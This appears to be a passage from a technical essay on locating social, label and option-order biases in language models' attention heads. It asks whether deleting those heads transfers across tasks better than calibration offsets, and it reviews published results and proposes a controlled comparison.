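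The prompt had a much larger effect than any of the selected heads. On 61 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers 97% of the time with the persona and 18% without it. An explicit instruction to be fair brought the rate to 28%, and neither adding that instruction nor removing the persona requires access to the network's internals.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that attention heads play a role. They used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was." For each occupation, they compared how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They call the average difference "selection bias", which here has nothing to do with the order of options.

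In Mistral 7B, the audit looked for the heads whose attention differed most between pairings of occupations and pronouns, and replaced each head's output with its average. Replacing ten heads lowered the bias from 34.1% to 27.0%. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 84.1% on unambiguous sentences that went against a stereotype, and slightly on sentences that fitted one. Because accuracy also rose, the fall in bias is hard to explain as a result of broken output.

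The experiment didn't replace random heads as a control, though, and replacing 20 heads worked less well, leaving a bias of 31.0%. Changing the prompt may also reduce bias more than replacing heads. In a multiple-choice version of the task, the bias was 16.4% when the model answered first with neutral placeholders and then with the original terms.

### Checks for a localisation claim

A high score shows only that a head's activity correlates with answers with a certain label. Researchers need to rule out other explanations before they can say that the head causes the bias.

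1. They should create cases in which the bias and the suspected confound come apart, then see which one the score follows. Further correlations are no substitute. Alam had predicted that the scores would follow length, and four additional correlational checks agreed before the experiment contradicted them.
2. They should compare the selected heads with many random sets of the same size from the same layers. If the selected set beats all $n$ random sets, the probability of that happening by chance is $1/(n+1)$. Alam recommends at least ten sets, but ten can't bring this below 9%. Reaching 5% takes 19.
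3. They should test the result with a measure that played no part in choosing the heads. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, chose heads by their effect on a test of associations between word vectors. They then changed sentences such as "women are emotional" to "men are emotional" and found that attention shifted more in the chosen heads than in others.
4. They should count broken answers on the same questions that they use to measure bias, and report the best and worst cases. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* reports language-modelling loss alongside fairness, which helps, but a model can predict ordinary text well and still fail on particular questions.
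5. They should show that the experiment can detect a change in the direction they claim. A set of heads whose removal makes answers less fair does not establish that an improvement would have been visible.
6. They should try a correction from outside, such as a changed prompt or, for label bias, an offset fitted on the same examples. Heads can pass all the other checks and still offer a worse repair than this.

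Alam estimates that the whole audit took less than 40 hours on one GPU from a free cloud service, including two runs that had to be repeated because the heads had not actually been switched off.

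## Whether mechanisms transfer better than fitted calibration parameters

Much of the case for repairing a bias inside the network rests on the hope that one repair will work for many prompts and tasks, whereas an offset may have to be re-estimated for each one. But a localisation that passes every check on one prompt can still fail on another. Researchers use "transfer" for three kinds of finding.

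- Recurrence: a search on a new task flags the same components.
- Carry-over: an intervention chosen on one task also helps on another.
- Advantage: the carried-over intervention works better than an offset carried over unchanged.

An offset might transfer just as well in cases of recurrence or carry-over, so a fix based on the mechanism would have to outperform the offset in those cases to show that it is more portable.

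### When a fixed deletion beats a fixed offset

Write $c_j(P)$ for the average amount that component $j$ adds to the score under prompt $P$, beyond any evidence it carries. The total bias $c(P)$ is the sum over all components. Suppose a user fits an offset on a source prompt $S$ and applies it unchanged to a target prompt $T$. The remaining bias is

$$c(T) - c(S)$$

If the user instead deletes a set of components $J$, and the deletion has no indirect effects, the remaining bias is

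$$\sum_{j \notin J} c_j(T)$$

The offset transfers well if the total bias stays the same, whereas the deletion transfers well if the deleted components still cause most of the bias, even if the bias changes in size or direction. In the made-up example below, a recency head biases the classifier towards the last example's label, and a feed-forward vector biases it towards one of the answer words. The user deletes only the head.

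| Prompt | From the head | From the vector | Total bias | Left after the source's offset | Left after deleting the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, last example positive | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| New subject, same format | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Last example negative | -1.5 | +0.5 | -1.0 | -3.0 | +0.5 |
| New answer words | +1.5 | -1.0 | +0.5 | -1.5 | -1.0 |

The offset does better than the deletion when only the subject changes. When the last label changes, the offset triples the size of the bias, while the deletion still works. With new answer words, both corrections increase the bias.

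### Do the same components recur?

Yu and colleagues give the clearest figures on recurrence. For each of three sets of questions, on general knowledge, mathematics and logic, they listed the 100 heads in each model that most favoured the word "No" in the instruction. The lists overlapped by 74% in Llama and Qwen, 76% in Mistral and 80% in Gemma. By chance, two lists of 100 would share only about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads, or about 22 of Gemma's 448.

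The overlap may be weaker evidence about bias than it seems. The score measures attention to two words in the instruction, and all three sets of questions came with an instruction containing those words. Heads that attend to "No" in the instruction regardless of what follows would recur across the sets even if they caused none of the wrong answers. The test also varied only the subject of the questions, which is the change a fixed offset should handle best.

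For judges, Feldhus and colleagues divided the number of components that two circuits share by the number found in either. Two circuits of 30 components with 20 in common would score 0.5. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of the five judging tasks shared about half of their components or more. (By this measure, two lists of 100 heads with 75 in common would score 0.6.)

They also traced circuits separately on two halves of one task's data, which gives a better baseline than chance. Circuits from the two halves overlapped at least as much as circuits from different tasks did. Paraphrasing the instructions made no clear difference, since the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as the circuits from the two halves overlapped each other. Renaming the field labels, the words that introduce each part of the prompt, noticeably reduced the overlap.

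Users often change the field labels in a prompt without thinking of it as a new task. Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on prompt formats that included "Review:" with "Sentiment:" and "Input:" with "Prediction:", but they ran a new search for each format.

Mechanisms may also recur less across tasks as models grow. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, different tasks used largely the same components, but the connections between those components overlapped less. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to several equivalent pathways in the larger models. If a bias had several equivalent pathways, deleting the one found on one task might leave another that produces the same bias on the next task.

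### Eight heads removed on six tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested transfer across tasks directly in Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model. They zeroed eight attention heads that UniBias had often flagged, using the same eight on six tasks without a new search. Five of the heads are in layers 18 and 19. Another is head 29 in layer 16, which favoured the last example in the recency experiment.

The table compares this fixed list with heads that UniBias selected separately for each prompt. The last two columns show output corrections, which Zhou and colleagues also estimated separately for each prompt.

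| Task | Uncorrected | Eight fixed heads | Heads selected per prompt | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 87.22 | 94.32 | 94.22 | 92.24 | 94.15 |
| MR (film reviews) | 89.37 | 92.43 | 92.61 | 91.77 | 92.35 |
| TREC (question types) | 72.92 | 77.60 | 80.68 | 76.44 | 77.16 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.73 | 44.20 | 44.67 | 43.72 | 43.57 |
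| RTE (implication) | 66.21 | 67.37 | 66.55 | 64.33 | 65.49 |
| COPA (cause or effect) | 67.60 | 68.00 | 68.50 | 67.80 | 60.40 |
| Average | 70.84 | 73.98 | 74.54 | 72.72 | 72.19 |

The full UniBias method averaged 74.84, but it also deletes feed-forward vectors. Compared with a new search that deletes only heads, the fixed list scored about 0.6 points lower and kept 85% of the gain. The same eight heads also worked with five different sets of solved examples per task. The standard deviation across these sets fell from 6.0 points to 0.6 on SST-2 and from 12.4 to 4.8 on TREC.

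On average, the fixed heads also beat both output corrections, even though the corrections used a new estimate for every prompt. This is the best evidence in any of the cases that an internal repair transfers well. The evidence would be weaker if the eight heads were chosen using the test tasks. Zhou and colleagues don't say which tasks they used to choose the heads, and they don't describe the six test tasks as held out. Their published counts of frequently flagged heads include MMLU, one of the six.

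The fixed heads' lead over the output corrections also depends heavily on a few tasks. COPA, which has only 100 test questions, accounts for 70% of the advantage over domain-context calibration, because that correction lowered accuracy on COPA by 7 points. On the other five tasks, the fixed heads lead by an average of 0.6 points. SST-2 and RTE account for two thirds of the advantage over contextual calibration. The comparison again omitted batch calibration.

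The experiment does show one convenience of deleting a head, which is that the same deletion can be applied whatever a task's answers are. The six tasks use five different sets of answers, from "positive" and "negative" to the letters A to D. An offset fitted to "positive" has no meaning in a task whose answers are "person" and "location", so a user can carry it from SST-2 to MR but not to TREC.

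### A repair that kept pushing toward Yes

Yu and colleagues retrained the heads on one dataset and tested the models on five others, so their design relied on the effects of retraining carrying over. On those five datasets, the models answered "Yes" more often but were hardly more accurate.

A further test added four solved examples to the prompt, and the retrained models again accepted more correct answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 8 points, compared with 17 on the same datasets without examples. The gain was smaller partly because the examples had already made most of the models more likely to answer "Yes".

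The examples reversed the bias on GSM8K math problems. The percentages below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that each answer is correct for the same number of questions.

| Model, four examples in the prompt | "Yes" when "Yes" is right | "Yes" when "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 72 → 87 | 61 → 77 |
| Mistral | 76 → 89 | 63 → 81 |
| Gemma | 88 → 89 | 61 → 62 |
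| Qwen | 77 → 83 | 52 → 63 |

Before retraining, the models already answered "Yes" to between 64% and 75% of these questions. Retraining made all four answer "Yes" more often, whereas an offset estimated on the new prompts would have moved them back toward "No". An intervention inside the network can therefore overcorrect, just as an outdated offset can. It removes or weakens one cause of the bias, and if the new prompt adds a cause that pushes the other way, the bias gets worse.

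The judge experiments show another way a direction can transfer without correcting errors. Steering with a direction from another rating task raised the ratings almost to the maximum, but raising every rating doesn't make a judge more accurate.

### Offsets carried over unchanged

Zheng and colleagues ran the corresponding test for offsets with PriDe, which divides out a model's prior preference for each option letter. They estimated this preference from 5% of the questions in one subject area and applied the estimate unchanged in another. The areas were the four subject groups of MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge.

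On average across 20 models, the priors carried over from one area to another still reduced the bias, but they slightly lowered accuracy when the areas were very different, for example from the humanities to ARC. Such transfer is plausible because a model's letter preferences tend to persist across subjects. LLaMA-30B favoured A and B on several benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C and B. All five areas also use four lettered options, so the priors applied to the same letters in each.

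The priors transferred slightly less well with five solved examples in the prompt. Examples can also change the bias, as with LLaMA-30B, which was biased against C with no examples but towards it with five. Correcting its five-example answers with a prior estimated without examples would therefore raise the probability of C when it should be lowered.

These results match the worked example. A fixed offset still works when the subject changes if the format and the answers stay the same, but it can do harm if the solved examples change. The few-shot corrections are limited in the same way, because a contextual estimate is specific to one prompt, and a domain-context estimate is specific to both the prompt and the task's vocabulary.

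### A weight update without a mechanism

Calibration methods often fail to generalise across datasets, according to Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*. They propose LoRA-1, their trained weight update against order effects, as a transferable alternative. The training reduces a version of their bias measure, which for a question $Q$ with $n$ options is

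$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Var}_\pi\, P(o_i \mid Q, \pi)$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders of the options. A model that gives every option the same probability in every order would have a perfect score of zero while knowing nothing. The training loss therefore also penalises spreading probability evenly over the options.

Guda and colleagues report that LoRA-1 lowered this measure by 58% on average and improved the standard deviation of accuracy by 27%. Because the measure is a variance, which squares the swings in probability, a 58% reduction means the swings were roughly a third smaller.

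Their criticism of calibration applies only partly to PriDe. They write that such methods typically need labelled data, but PriDe needs none, and its prior transferred reasonably well between subject areas. They are right that one fixed correction can't make a model consistent when its order effects differ from question to question.

Because the training never identifies the components that cause the bias, its success on new datasets would be evidence for changing the weights but not for explaining the bias first. A comparison between a localised repair and a fixed offset could include this kind of training as another control.

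### How much refitting costs

Transfer is valuable only to the extent that refitting is difficult. Suppose a user re-estimates an offset by averaging the scores of $M$ unlabelled inputs from the new task. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the evidence averages zero over the task, the estimate has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If a carried-over repair leaves a bias of size $r$, the new estimate is closer to the truth on average once

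$$M > \left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of 2 and a leftover bias of 0.5, this takes 17 inputs. That is consistent with the PaLM 2 experiments, where batch calibration did well with about ten.

Refitting PriDe requires extra runs of the model but still no labels. On a benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions, using 5% of them means asking 50 questions with the options in three more orders, which adds 150 runs. The estimates were already stable with 2%, which would add 60. Zheng and colleagues recommend re-estimating whenever the subject is likely to change, because it takes so little computation.

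A new UniBias search needs about 40 unlabelled examples per class, or 240 for the six classes of TREC, as well as access to the network's internals. An offset takes ten inputs to refit. Avoiding a refit therefore saves more work for a deletion than for an offset, but that isn't a reason to prefer deletion, because the saving matters only to someone who has already decided to use deletion.

A user can't always refit an offset so easily, though. The inputs may arrive one at a time, each with its own solved examples, so that no two share a prompt. Or most of the inputs may have the same right answer, so even a large batch gives a misleading average. A repair that transfers without a new estimate would be most useful in these cases.

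### A direct comparison

Zhou and colleagues transferred a deletion but re-estimated their output corrections. Zheng and colleagues transferred an offset but tested no internal repair, and Yu and colleagues did not compare their retraining with any output correction. A direct comparison would fit an internal repair and an output correction on the same source tasks, then test both unchanged on the same targets.

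A test of transfer could use Llama-2 7B, to allow comparison with the published list of eight heads, along with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The targets should cover three kinds of change, because the two corrections probably fail under different kinds.

| Change | Source | Targets | Can the offset carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | SST-2 with one set of examples | SST-2 with other examples, orders and field labels | Yes |
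| Task, same answers | SST-2; ARC-Challenge; StrategyQA | Product reviews; MMLU subjects; MuSiQue as yes/no questions | Yes |
| Task and answers | SST-2 | TREC; news topics; COPA | No |

Both sides would get the same 40 unlabelled inputs per class from each source, and nothing from the targets. The researchers would have to choose the heads, the thresholds and the number of deletions before looking at any target. They would then run the following treatments on each one:

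1. No correction.
2. The source's offset, unchanged. If the search for heads used prompts in several orders, this control should have a separate constant for each possible last label, since the output side is entitled to the same information.
3. The source's deletion, unchanged.
4. Deletion of 19 random sets of components, matched to the selected set by type, number and layer.
5. An offset refitted on 10, and then 50, unlabelled target inputs.
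6. A deletion selected anew on the target, to show how much the internal method lost in transfer.

The main measure would be accuracy, reported separately for each correct answer so that a reversed bias is visible. For tasks with two answers, the researchers should also compare the AUC before and after the deletion. An offset can't change the AUC, so a consistent rise on the targets would show that the deletion removed bias that varied between inputs. They should also count invalid replies and report both the worst target and the average.

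Six tasks are too few to test whether mechanisms transfer better than fitted calibration parameters. If two corrections disagree on 10% of the inputs, the difference in their accuracy on a target with 1,000 inputs has a standard error of at most about one percentage point. Averaging over 20 such targets reduces this to about 0.2 points, although real differences between the tasks will add to the uncertainty.

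The mechanistic approach would win if, on most targets, the unchanged deletion beat both the unchanged offset and the offset refitted on ten inputs. If the deletion beat only the unchanged offset, it would be useful mainly to people who can't collect ten inputs. If the unchanged offset did as well as the deletion wherever the answers stayed the same, the deletion would transfer better only to tasks with new answers, and there it would still have to beat a refitted offset.
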